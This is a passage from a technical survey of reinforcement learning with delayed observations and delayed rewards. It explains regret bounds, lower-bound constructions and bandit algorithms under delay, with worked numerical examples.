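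The guarantee therefore assumes that the process and the expert are smooth, in the sense that small differences between states lead to small differences in what the agent should do. It uses three constants:

- L_T limits how far the state moves in one step, on average.
- L_π limits how much the expert's choice of action changes per unit of distance between two states.
- L_Q limits how much the expert's value Q changes per unit of change in the action.

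With a delay of d steps, the imitator's value falls below the expert's by at most

2 d L_T L_Q L_π / (1 − γ).

The true state is on average at most d × L_T from the last observed state, so two states drawn from the belief are on average at most 2d × L_T apart. Multiplying this distance by L_π gives a bound on how much the expert's actions in those two states differ, and multiplying by L_Q gives a bound on the resulting loss of value. The lemma then adds up the losses over the horizon.

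In the guessing game with p = 0.1, L_T is 0.1. L_π and L_Q are both 1 if the two states are one unit apart and the two answers are also one unit apart. With a delay of two steps, the bound on the loss is 0.4 per step. The imitator names the last observed state with probability 0.82 and the other with probability 0.18, so it is right with probability 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70 and loses 0.30 per step. The best delayed policy loses only 0.18. With a delay of five steps, the bound is 1, which is the whole reward, while the imitator loses 0.45.

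This bound is linear in the delay, but it doesn't go to zero when transitions are deterministic, because it measures how far the state has moved rather than how uncertain the agent is. Liotet and colleagues give a second bound for states that are lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds. It replaces d × L_T with the average standard deviation of the belief, which is zero when the agent can compute the current state exactly. If independent disturbances simply add up, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the delay, so a delay four times as long doubles the bound. In an unstable system, the standard deviation can grow much faster.

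They also show that the second bound cannot be improved much in general. For any positive L_π and L_Q, there is a process in which every delayed policy, including the best one, loses at least

√(2/π) L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)

times the average standard deviation of the belief. Here π under the square root is the number 3.14…, so the factor is about 0.8, compared with 2 in the upper bound. In such a process the loss comes mostly from the delay, and a cleverer method than imitation could recover only part of it.

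The smoothness assumption is strong. Liotet and colleagues cite a result that gives a finite L_Q when γ L_P (1 + L_π) is less than 1, where L_P bounds how much one step can magnify a small difference between two situations. For γ = 0.9 and L_P = 1, L_π must be below about 0.11. A pendulum balanced upright magnifies small differences, so its L_P is above 1, and at 1.1 the limit on L_π falls to about 0.01. Q may still be smooth if the condition fails, but then the user has to establish L_Q another way. The guarantee is therefore hardest to apply to unstable systems, where a late correction can do the most damage.

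The bound helps in choosing which expert to copy. An expert that reacts sharply to small changes may earn more reward without delay, but its imitator can lose more when there is delay. A smoother expert may therefore produce a better delayed policy, even if it performs slightly worse without delay. The bound covers only a perfect imitator, so losses from the expert's own mistakes and from errors in copying it are additional.

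### Using only the last observation

A memoryless policy ignores the pending actions and chooses from the last observed state alone. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, keeps a value for each state-action pair and adjusts it as rewards arrive. Under a delay, it would credit a newly arrived reward to the last observed state s and the action the agent has just chosen. dSARSA, which Schuitema and colleagues introduced in 2010, instead credits the reward to s and the oldest pending action, which is the one that acted on s.

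This corrects the credit assignment but not the choice of action. If the dock is in cell 7 and the robot was last seen in cell 5, the table correctly shows that "right" is the best action in cell 5. But if two "right" actions are already pending, the robot is probably at the dock, and another "right" would move it past. Liotet reports good practical results for dSARSA but no bound on how much performance it loses.

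A memoryless policy can do better if it also uses the current step number. Suppose the robot starts in cell 5, the dock is in cell 6, the wheels never slip and the robot can also stay still. With an observation delay of two steps, it sees cell 5 at each of the first three steps. A fixed rule for cell 5 gives the same instruction each time, so the robot either never leaves or drives past the dock. A rule that also uses the step number can choose "right" at step 1 and "stay" afterwards.

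Derman and colleagues claim that a policy never needs more than the step number and the observed state. They prove that for any policy that uses the whole history, there is one that uses only these two and gives the same joint probabilities for the observed state and the action the agent chooses on seeing it. They conclude that the best policy of this kind earns as much reward as the best policy overall, and that it can be deterministic.

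The conclusion doesn't follow, because the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, and the theorem doesn't fix the joint probabilities for that state. An example with a delay of one step shows this. The world starts in A or B with equal probability. From A it moves to C with probability 0.9 and to D with probability 0.1, and from B these probabilities are reversed. "Left" earns 1 in C, and "right" earns 1 in D. From either state, "left" leads to E, where "left" earns 1, and "right" leads to F, where "right" earns 1. So at the last step the agent can earn 1 by repeating its previous action.

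When the agent acts in C or D, it has seen only A or B. It chooses "left" after A and "right" after B, and earns 0.9 on average. When it acts in E or F, it has seen only C or D. If it knows its pending action, it repeats that action and earns 1, for a total of 1.9. An agent that knows only the step number and the last observed state has to guess its pending action. After C, it had probably seen A and chosen "left", so it chooses "left" again and is right with probability 0.9, for a total of 1.8. If it always chose "left", it would earn 1 at the last step but only 0.5 at the step before, for a total of 1.5. No policy of this kind earns more than 1.8.

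Liotet reads the theorem more narrowly, as showing that the best memoryless policy needs only the last observed state and the step number. Derman and colleagues' algorithm does use the pending actions, to predict the state in which its next action will take effect. They describe it as a policy that varies with time, because the list of pending actions changes from step to step. But when transitions are random, the list at a given step depends on what the agent observed earlier, which the step number doesn't determine. The step number is enough if the agent knows its starting state and the transitions are deterministic, because a fixed plan then determines every pending action in advance. In the guessing game, the agent doesn't even need the step number, since its answers don't affect the world.

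## How much more data learning needs when observations are late

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn them from experience. With 100 states, 4 actions and a constant delay of ten steps, there are about 420 million pairs of augmented state and new action. An agent that treated the augmented problem as an ordinary MDP with unknown transition probabilities would have to try each pair, probably many times.

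Walsh and colleagues pointed out that this is unnecessary. The agent already knows how the list of pending actions changes, so it only has to learn P(s′ | s, a₁), the probability that the oldest pending action, a₁, leads from the last observed state, s, to s′. The 420 million transitions therefore depend on only 400 unknown distributions, one for each ordinary state and action, which is the same number as without delay.

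Suppose the corridor robot has chosen "right" in cell 5 50 times and its wheels slipped 5 times. It estimates that the move succeeds with probability 0.9, and this estimate applies to (5, right, right), (5, right, left) and every longer list that starts with (5, right). Walsh and colleagues proposed learning this one-step model first, then using it to build the augmented problem and planning there. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the size of the original problem, although planning can still take exponential time.

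The method depends on late states arriving eventually. To count a transition, the agent needs the state, the action and the next state, and the last few states of an episode arrive only after it has ended. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies a broader class of problems, in which the agent sees only noisy signals while it acts but learns the true states after each episode. According to *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023), which restates the result, the regret over K episodes grows as √((SO + SA)K) times a polynomial in the episode length, where O is the number of possible signals. Chen and colleagues could not transfer that analysis directly to delay, where each observation is an old state rather than a signal about the present one.

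### Lee and Jamieson's algorithm

Lee and Jamieson turn this idea into an algorithm with a nearly optimal guarantee. They consider K episodes of H steps each, with known rewards between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that stay the same throughout.

The algorithm first builds the augmented process for random delays and adds the current time step to each state. Several states may arrive at once, so the process also has intermediate states, in which the agent takes no action, to handle the arrivals one at a time. After each arrival, a random draw determines whether another follows.

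Next, it pools its data by original state and action. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, regardless of what else was pending, and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of those times that led to s′. If the agent doesn't know the delay probabilities, it estimates them from counts too. To estimate the chance that a gap ends after k steps, it takes all past gaps of at least k steps and finds the fraction that lasted exactly k. This requires the agent to learn the true gaps after each episode.

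The third ingredient is an optimism bonus. Write a′ for the list that remains once a₁ has dropped out. The algorithm estimates the value of observing the result of a₁ as

r(s, a₁) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′, a′) + c₁ √(σ² ℓ / N) + c₂ H ℓ / N,

and never lets the estimate exceed H, the largest possible total reward. Here σ² is the variance of V over the possible next states, N is N(s, a₁), and ℓ is a logarithmic factor that grows with the length of the list. The last two terms are the bonus. They are large when the agent has little data, and they make it very likely that the estimate is at least as high as the true best value. An action can therefore look good because it is good or because the agent has rarely tried it. If the agent picks the action that looks best, it either earns close to the best possible reward or collects data where it has too little.

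Finally, the algorithm plans backwards from the end of the episode, where only rewards from pending actions remain, to the first step. At each step it applies the value equation for the augmented problem, using the estimated probabilities and the bonus, and chooses the best action in every augmented state. The agent follows the resulting policy for one episode, waits for the late states, updates its counts and plans again.

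The constants are better suited to a proof than to practical use. Lee and Jamieson set c₁ to 20/3 and c₂ to 400/9. With 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps, a delay of ten steps, a million episodes and a 1% chance of failure, the last term alone keeps the estimate for a state and action at its maximum until the agent has tried that pair about 2,400 times.

### Why a million action lists need only a few times more data

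Each list of pending actions gives its own values to the possible next states, so the estimate P̂ has to be accurate for all these sets of values at once. A ten-step delay with four actions gives about a million lists. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, estimating the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε takes

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For one list and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.3. To make the total probability of failure 0.01 over a million lists, the agent divides δ by a million, which raises the logarithm to 19.2. The same samples serve every list, so a million lists need only 3.6 times as much data as one. In general, the A^d lists add d × ln A to the logarithm, which is linear in the delay.

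The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses. Because the estimates are optimistic, the agent loses no more in an episode than roughly the sum of the bonuses along its path. Most of this sum comes from terms of the form √(σ² ℓ / N), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total to

√(sum of all σ²) × √(sum of all ℓ/N).

In one episode, the variances add up to at most H² on average, since the total reward lies between 0 and H. Over K episodes, that makes KH². In the second sum, N rises by one each time the agent tries a given state and action, so each of the S × A pairs contributes about 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows only logarithmically. Leaving out logarithms, ℓ is proportional to Dmax, and the second sum is about Dmax × S × A. The regret is therefore at most of order

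H √(Dmax S A K).

There is also a limit on how much extra data a long delay can require. If a state and action can lead to at most B next states, the agent can estimate those B probabilities accurately enough to average any values over them, including the values for every possible list. This replaces the factor Dmax with B, so the bound uses whichever is smaller. The bound also has a term of order HBSA, which hardly grows with the number of episodes. In the corridor, B is 2, because the robot either moves or stays. For each cell and command, it has to learn only the probability of slipping. Once it knows this accurately, it can predict the result of a list of any length.

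If the agent must also learn how random delays behave, the bound gains a term of order H√(Δmax S A K), where Δmax is the longest possible gap between arrivals. This matters when B is small. If the gaps can last 20 steps, the robot in the corridor has to learn many more numbers to describe its network than to describe its wheels. But overestimating the delay hardly affects the guarantee. Lee and Jamieson show that the bound adapts to the delays that can follow each state and action, even if the agent has only a crude upper limit for them.

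### How the earlier guarantees compare

Without delay, the best possible rate in this setting is H√(SAK). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives √(H³SAK), which is larger by a factor of √H because the book allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step, so there are H times as many distributions to learn. The book also shows that the MVP algorithm reaches this rate. Lee and Jamieson's method is MVP with pooled counts and a larger bonus.

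The 2007 paper by Walsh and colleagues argued that a polynomial number of samples was enough but gave no formula. Lee and Jamieson quote one from the later journal version, *Learning and planning in environments with delayed feedback* (2009). To come within ε of the best discounted value, it needs experience of order

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

The formula doesn't contain the delay, as one would expect from a method that learns each distribution well enough for any list of actions and needs up to S times as many samples to do so. But the bound is very loose. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of one-tenth of the largest possible value, it gives 40 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

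Chen and colleagues proved a regret bound of order Dmax^(5/2) √(H³SAK) in 2023. It had the right dependence on S, A and K, which showed that the augmented states don't have to be learned one by one, but it grew much too fast with the delay. Lee and Jamieson's bound is smaller by a factor of √H × Dmax², which is 1,000 for episodes of 100 steps and a delay of ten. The number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average regret grows with the square of the bound, so in this example Chen and colleagues' bound requires a million times as many. Lee and Jamieson attribute the √H improvement to bonuses that depend on the variance. Chen and colleagues' bonuses are set as if the next value could vary over the whole range from 0 to H.

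Chen and colleagues also proved a lower limit on regret that grows with the square root of the delay, and suspected that it could be improved. Converted to fixed transition probabilities, the limit is of order √(H Dmax S A K). Since the delay cannot usefully exceed the episode length H, this is never more than the H√(SAK) regret of learning without delay. The limit therefore left open whether delay makes learning harder.

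### A task that is harder to learn because of the delay

Lee and Jamieson answered that question by constructing a task on which every algorithm must do badly. The agent first walks down a tree of states to one of many leaves and takes an action there. This action sends it at random to a hidden state (i, b), where i is a countdown between 1 and D and b is 0 or 1. The countdown drops by one at each step, whatever the agent does. When the countdown is at 1, the agent has to choose the action that equals b. If it chooses correctly, it earns 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it earns nothing.

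With a long enough delay, the agent sees neither i nor b in time. It has to commit to a code of D answers, of which only the i-th will count. For each leaf and action, the D starting values of the countdown are equally likely, and for a given i, b is 1 with probability (1 + θᵢ)/2. The best answer for position i is the more likely value of b, so the best code succeeds with probability

½ + (|θ₁| + … + |θ_D|) / (2D).

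Some leaves and actions lead to more predictable values of b than others, and the agent has to find the best of them. Without delay, the agent would see b, always answer correctly, and do equally well from every leaf, so it would not need to search.

Each visit eventually reveals one pair (i, b), which is like seeing one flip of one of D coins. The agent has to estimate how biased the coins are on average, regardless of direction. The overall share of heads doesn't help, because coins that favour heads can cancel out coins that favour tails, so the agent has to see the same coins many times. Lee and Jamieson prove that estimating the average size of the bias to within ε takes at least about D/(ε² log D) flips in the worst case, compared with only about 1/ε² for the overall share of heads.

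The proof compares two random ways of choosing the biases. Both give the same average bias, average squared bias, and so on up to a power of about log D, but they differ in the average absolute value of the bias. The probability of each result from a few flips of one coin depends only on the first few of these averages, so the two cases look almost identical until the agent has a lot of data. This proves the task is hard even before the agent has to learn the right code.

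For long enough runs, the resulting lower bound on regret is of order H√(D̃SAK / log D̃), where D̃ is the smallest of Dmax, H/4, B/2 and S/4 − 1, and must exceed some constant. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from constants and logarithms. Lee and Jamieson describe the result as the first rigorous proof that shorter delays reduce the amount of data learning needs. The bound is for the worst case, and a task such as the corridor, with two possible next states, can be far easier.

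### What a delay 16 times longer costs

Dividing the regret by K gives the average loss per episode. As a share of the largest possible reward, H, it is of order √(Dmax S A / K). To bring this share down to η, the agent needs about

Dmax S A / η²

episodes. If the delay becomes 16 times longer, the total regret over the same number of episodes rises by a factor of 4, and the number of episodes needed for the same average regret rises by a factor of 16. This continues until the delay reaches the branching factor. The table shows the change relative to a delay of one step, leaving out constants and logarithms.

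| Longest delay | Regret, B = 64 | Episodes, B = 64 | Regret, B = 8 | Episodes, B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 2.8 | 8 |

This growth can be much smaller when delays are short, because the full upper bound adds the part due to the delay, Dmax × ln A, to another logarithm, which is about 40 in the example with a million episodes. With four actions, the delay's part exceeds the other logarithm only when the delay is above about 30 steps. If B is large, increasing the delay from one step to 16 in that example raises the guarantee's leading term by about a third, not by a factor of 4.

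Longer delays increase the computation needed far more than the data needed. If shorter steps turn a delay of 5 steps into one of 20, the number of episodes needed rises only about fourfold, but with four actions the number of action lists rises about a billionfold. Lee and Jamieson's algorithm plans over all of these lists again in every episode. With 100 states, 4 actions, random delays of up to 10 steps and episodes of 100 steps, it must compute about 14 billion values per episode, before counting the steps since the last arrival. Planning is computationally hard even when the probabilities are known, so it is unlikely that any learning algorithm can avoid this growth in computation on every problem.

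### What no amount of data recovers

All these regret bounds compare the agent with the best policy under the same delay. An agent whose average regret has fallen to zero can therefore still collect less reward than an agent without delay, as in the two-state guessing game. Its regret against the best undelayed policy would then keep growing at every step, however much it learned.

Chen and colleagues study this remaining gap separately. They bound it by adding up two quantities for each step. The first is the reward the agent loses because it must choose a single action for all the states it might be in. The second measures how much the best delayed and undelayed policies differ in the last observed states and pending actions they produce. Both are zero when transitions are deterministic. The second can make the bound very loose, because it includes differences in behaviour that don't affect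 the reward. In the guessing game, for example, the two policies give different answers and so have different pending actions, but the answers never change the world.

They also give an example similar to the one in which the agent has to call a coin at a fixed step. With a delay of d steps, the agent sees the state it needs just in time and loses no reward, but with a delay of d + 1 it loses half the available reward. One extra step of delay can therefore cause a sudden loss in value, whereas the bound on the data needed for learning rises gradually.

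Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a row of 20 states, with five actions and episodes of ten steps. The two middle states give a reward of 1. One action moves towards the middle with probability 0.99 in one version of the task and 0.8 in the other, and the other four actions mostly move away from it. Regret, averaged over three runs, rose with the delay in both versions. The algorithm's exploration bonus grows with its delay setting, so some of the increase may come from the algorithm exploring longer than the task requires.

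They also report a gap between the delayed and undelayed optima in the same task. As their delay parameter goes from 1 to 4, the gap rises from 0.0018 to 0.2124 per episode in the nearly deterministic version and from 0.0071 to 0.3280 in the noisier one. They take this as support for their analysis, but old information cannot cause a loss in this task, because moving towards the middle is the best action in every state. Two optimal agents that start alike should therefore earn the same at any delay. The gaps may come from the opening steps, which Chen and colleagues fill with random actions that mostly move away from the middle.

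### When observations never arrive

Learning becomes harder if some states are lost for good. Chen and colleagues assume that each state and its reward arrive with probability at least λ, independently of each other observation, and that the agent knows when one is missing. To learn a one-step transition directly, it has to see two states in a row, which has a probability of at least λ². Their first algorithm keeps a set of all the models that fit the data reasonably well, and follows the best policy for the most favourable model in the set. When λ is small, its regret is at most of order

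√(H³S²AK) / λ².

If only one observation in ten arrives, the factor 1/λ² is 100, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The bound also contains S² where the bounds for delay contain S, which makes the regret bound another 10 times larger with 100 states.

A second algorithm has a bound of order H⁴√(SAK) for large K, but only if the probability of losing an observation is sufficiently below 1/A. Each additional consecutive loss multiplies the number of action lists by A. If the loss probability is below 1/A, the probability of a long list falls faster than the number of such lists grows, so the agent can do well while knowing little about them. With four actions, this means losing fewer than a quarter of the observations. Even if at most one in 16 is lost, the better rate applies only after about S⁶ episodes, which is a trillion for 100 states. Chen and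 colleagues suspect that 1/A marks a real change in which strategies work best, but they don't prove it.

The agent's actions may also affect whether it sees the state. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give each action its own probability of revealing the next state. Their example is a doctor choosing between an accurate but invasive test and a safer one that reveals less. After each observation, the agent commits to a sequence of actions and follows it until the next observation, when it also learns the total reward it has earned since the previous observation.

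Their guarantee applies when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of m known features of the state and action. The agent can then predict the effect of a long sequence of actions without a separate entry for each sequence. If it has a good enough estimate of how the features change under such sequences, its regret relative to the best policy under the same limits on observation is of order √(m³K/(1 − γ)³). This matches the known rate for linear problems in which the agent sees every state. But for a finite problem with no simpler description, m is S × A. With 100 states and 4 actions, m^(3/2) is 8,000, whereas the corresponding factor in the bounds for finite problems, √(SA), is 20.

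## What late rewards cost a learner that sees its current state

An agent may see its current state on time but have to wait for the data it needs to improve its policy. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) gives the example of a clinic that learns how a treatment worked only when the patient returns, and has to treat other patients in the meantime. A wearable device has a similar delay if it sends its data to a separate machine that computes the policy updates.

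Late rewards slow learning but don't lower the best reachable value, as long as the agent can match each reward to the action that earned it, because the policy still acts on the current state. The agent also has no pending actions to track, and *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) shows that it can learn without the exponential computation that late observations may require. It does lose reward while it keeps using a policy that the missing data would have corrected.

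### Bandits with random rewards

A bandit is a decision problem with no changing state. At each of T rounds, the agent picks one of A actions and earns a reward. For example, a website chooses which advert to show each visitor, and finds out later whether the visitor clicked. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds to the regret if each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but multiplies the regret of the methods they studied if an adversary can set the rewards differently at every round.

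For random rewards, a wrapper around an ordinary bandit algorithm can keep a queue of unused rewards for each action. When the inner algorithm chooses an action, the wrapper passes it a reward from that action's queue without playing the action. If the queue is empty, the wrapper plays the action every round until a reward for it arrives. Rewards drawn from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the inner algorithm learns exactly as it would without delay. The wrapper may repeat a bad action while it waits, but the number of extra plays is at most the largest number of that action's rewards outstanding at any one time.

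Suppose visitors click on one advert with probability 0.2 and on another with probability 0.1. Over 100,000 visitors, UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is guaranteed to lose at most about 921 clicks. If every result arrives 100 visitors late, the wrapper shows the worse advert at most 100 extra times, so it loses at most 10 more clicks, however many visitors there are.

If delays are random, how much they hurt the learner depends mainly on the mean delay. A single reward that takes 50,000 rounds to arrive adds only one to the number missing at any moment. The expected number missing is at most the mean delay, and Joulani and colleagues show that the largest number during a run is only slightly higher.

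With many actions, the waits can add up to A times the mean delay. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, report that later algorithms removed the factor A. They also study delays that depend on the reward itself, which the queue method rules out. For example, a website may take longer to confirm a large purchase than a click, so the first results to arrive make an advert look worse than it is. In an ordinary bandit, the extra regret is still at most of the order of the largest mean delay of any action. But in a linear bandit the expected reward is a linear function of m features, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the extra regret can then be √m times as large, or ten times as large for 100 features. If the delay doesn't depend on the reward, the number of features has no effect on the extra regret.

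### Bandits with rewards set by an adversary

When an adversary sets the rewards, a reward from an earlier round can't stand in for a new one. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn. With a constant delay of d rounds, d + 1 copies are enough for each to receive its last result before its next turn. Each copy plays T/(d + 1) rounds without delay. If the ordinary algorithm has regret √(AT), the copies together have regret

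(d + 1) √(AT/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)AT).

The delay therefore multiplies the regret by √(d + 1). The copies don't share what they learn, so a better method might exist. Joulani and colleagues said they had no matching lower bound for bandits.

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, settled the case of a constant delay. Leaving out logarithms, the best possible regret is of order √((A + d)T), so the delay adds to the number of actions instead of multiplying it. With 100 actions and a delay of 100 rounds, this is about 14√T, compared with 100√T for the separate copies. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, extended the result to delays that vary in any way. Their regret is at most

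4√(AT) + √(8 D_tot ln A),

and the algorithm doesn't need to know the delays or the number of rounds in advance. It counts how many results are missing at each round and takes smaller learning steps as the running total of these counts grows. By the end, this total equals D_tot, because a result that is d rounds late is missing for d rounds.

The square root of D_tot comes from a trade-off over the size of the learning steps. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse it by comparing the learner with an imaginary one that has no delay and can even see the current round's losses. In the simplest case, where the learner eventually sees the loss of every action, a step size of η costs about 1/η in slow learning. Each missing result also puts the real learner about η behind the imaginary one. Counting the current round too, the regret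 is of order

1/η + η(T + D_tot),

leaving out logarithms. The best step size is 1/√(T + D_tot), which gives regret of order √(T + D_tot).

An adversary can force nearly this much regret by keeping the rewards the same within each block of d rounds. With a delay of d, the learner sees nothing from a block until the block is over. It effectively makes T/d decisions, each worth up to d, so its regret is of order d√(T/d) = √(dT), where dT is the total delay. Regret here is measured against the best single action over the whole run. A learner without delay could do better than any single action by following the changes, but this regret doesn't count what the delayed learner loses by being unable to do so.

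A few very long delays need not add this much regret. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 rounds, the results of the first 100 arrive only at the end and the rest arrive immediately. Then D_tot is nearly 1,000,000 and √D_tot is nearly 1,000, but ignoring the 100 late results adds at most 100 to the regret. Zimmert and Seldin's refined algorithm gets a similar benefit by leaving very late results out of the count that sets its step size.

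The way the learner generalises can matter more than the length of the delay. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a new situation each round, when the losses arrive late. If the agent competes with a finite list of N policies, its regret is at most of order √(AT ln N) + √(D_tot ln N), which is the best possible. But if the agent relies on a separate prediction algorithm to estimate the losses, Levy and colleagues prove that a delay of one round can cause regret proportional to T, even if that algorithm would make no errors without delay. The algorithm can be right every time by switching to a different prediction rule each round, and a learner one round behind then always has the wrong rule. Their regret bound for this approach therefore requires predictions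 that change little from round to round. It also requires the losses to arrive in order.

### MDPs with random delays

In an MDP, the rewards alone may arrive late, or the whole record of an episode may, in which case the learning algorithm also has to wait for the transition data.

Howson and colleagues study late records with independent random delays. Their "active" method updates the policy whenever data arrive. Their "lazy" method waits until the number of recorded visits to some state and action, at some step of the episode, has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/α. For lazy updating, the regret is at most of order

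(1 + 1/α) × (ordinary regret bound) + H²SA × (mean delay) / ln(1 + 1/α).

As in the random bandit, the delay term doesn't grow with the number of episodes, K, but it can still be large. With S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, episodes of H = 10 steps, a mean delay of 100 episodes and α = 1, it is about 1.15 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent can earn at most 10 per episode, so this equals the maximum reward from 115,000 episodes. If only the rewards are late, the agent can learn the transitions without delay. For one standard algorithm, Howson and colleagues prove that this reduces the delay term to HSA times the mean delay.

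Howson and colleagues tested active and lazy updating on chains of 5 to 30 states, with a reward only at the far end and mean delays of up to 500 episodes. In the longest chain, regret at the end of the run rose linearly with the mean delay, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best, although its guarantee is weaker. For some algorithms, its proof increases the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √H, which they attribute to the analysis. Lazy updating came close to active updating when α was large. With α = 1, it was the least sensitive to whether the delays were constant or random.

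Late records can also waste exploration, because an optimistic agent may keep choosing the same rarely tried action until the results arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues proposed choosing actions at random in each state until enough results have come back, so that the agent tries them all during the same wait. This removes a factor of A from the worst-case loss due to delay. In Howson and colleagues' chains, however, it did worse than both of their methods, which in some runs found the best policy before the random phase ended. The random phase also depends on the longest delay, which is often unknown.

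### MDPs whose losses change between episodes

In an adversarial MDP, the transition probabilities stay fixed, but an adversary chooses new losses for every episode. Regret is measured against the best fixed policy over the whole run. In 2020, Lancewicki and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(K + D_tot), omitting other factors, for a learner that eventually sees the losses of every state and action. For a learner that sees only the losses on its own path, their bound is of order (K + D_tot)^(2/3). *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) reduced the second bound to √(K + D_tot).

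Suppose a learner runs 10,000 episodes and each report arrives 100 episodes late. D_tot is then 1,000,000, and √(K + D_tot) is about 1,005, compared with 100 without delay. The older bound gives about 10,067.

The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,005 is before constants, and in a large MDP the real increase can be much smaller. The known lower limit on regret is of order

H√(SAK) + H√D_tot,

where S here counts a state separately for each step of the episode. With 100 states at each of 10 steps and 4 actions, SA is 4,000. The first term is about 63,000 and the second is 10,000, so the delay adds about 16%. The delay's term is larger than the first only when the average delay is more than SA episodes. If the learner ran 101 separate copies instead, the delay would multiply the whole regret by about 10.

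Lancewicki and colleagues tested their method, which updates as soon as data arrives, in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Delays averaged 10 episodes and reached about 60. The method gave much lower costs than either running separate copies of a learner or holding back every report to match the longest delay.

### Updating a policy with data from an older one

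A learner that sees only the losses on its own path has to correct for how often it takes each action. If it takes an action with probability 0.1 and observes a loss of 0.8, it records an estimate of 0.8/0.1 = 8. When it takes a different action, it records 0 for this one, so the estimate is right on average. In an MDP, it also divides by the probability of reaching the state.

Delay makes these large estimates more disruptive. Suppose that by the time the report arrives, the learner takes the action with probability 0.4. An estimate of 8 from a single observation would then sharply change a policy that uses the action four times as often as before. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, multiply the estimate by

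(old probability) / max(old probability, current probability).

Here the ratio is 0.1/0.4, which reduces the estimate from 8 to 2. If the action's probability has fallen instead, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same. The corrected estimate of the loss is too low on average for actions that have become more probable, but this bias is small if the policy changes slowly.

Jin and colleagues had used a similar correction, but their method solves a large optimisation problem over the whole MDP in every episode, while the 2023 method updates each state separately. Lancewicki and colleagues also report that adding the ratio to PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm, improved its performance under delay in simulated robot tasks.

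In 2026, *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* improved the dependence on the number of states. The table gives the bounds in that paper's notation, omitting constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K or D_tot.

| Result | Main term | Term for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2022 | HS√(AK) | H(SA)^(1/4) √D_tot |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2023 | H²S√(AK) | H³√D_tot |
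| *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, 2026 | H^(5/2) √(SAK) | H³√D_tot |
| Lower limit | H√(SAK) | H√D_tot |

The 2026 bound is the first to match the lower bound in S, A, K and D_tot together, but its dependence on the episode length H is worse. Its main term is smaller than Jin and colleagues' only when S is greater than H³, and its delay term is smaller only when SA is greater than H⁸. For episodes of ten steps, these thresholds are 1,000 and 100 million. The version without delay also has a fixed term of order H⁴S²A, which is 40 billion for ten-step episodes with S = 1,000 and A = 4.

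To correct its estimates, the learner needs the probability q that an old policy visits a given state and action. Earlier methods inferred q from past episodes, and uncertainty about the transitions added a factor of √S to the regret. The new method deliberately waits for later episodes and counts how many pass before the next visit, a count that averages 1/q. The policy has changed by then, so the learner randomly discards some of the later episodes so that the rest have the same distribution as episodes under the old policy. It can do this without knowing the transition probabilities, because they are the same for both policies and cancel out. The waiting adds regret of the same order in S, A and K as the estimation error. If the environment also delays the losses, the learner starts counting when they arrive and skips episodes whose losses arrive too late.

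The same approach works when the transitions and losses are linear in m known features, with regret of order m³H⁴√K + m^(3/2) H³√D_tot. The only earlier bound for this case with delay grew as K^(3/4) + D_tot^(3/4) and required a simulator. The new results cover late losses but not late records of states and actions.

### Rewards that the agent cannot match to its actions

Suppose an agent with anonymous rewards alternates between actions a and b, and from the second round on receives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The 1s could come from a with no delay or from b with a delay of one round. The agent can't tell which by continuing to alternate, but it could by playing a ten times in a row.

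Repeating an action also helps when delays are random. If the agent plays one action for a block of 1,000 rounds and the mean delay is 10, about 10 rewards from earlier actions arrive during the block and about 10 of its own arrive afterwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the block's average is off by at most about 0.01. The agent needs some idea of the mean delay to choose the block length. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a harder case in which the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive at each round. If the agent knows the expected delay, or a bound on it, delay still only adds to the regret. When the delays are bounded, the paper's algorithm has the same worst-case regret as if the agent could match every reward to its action.

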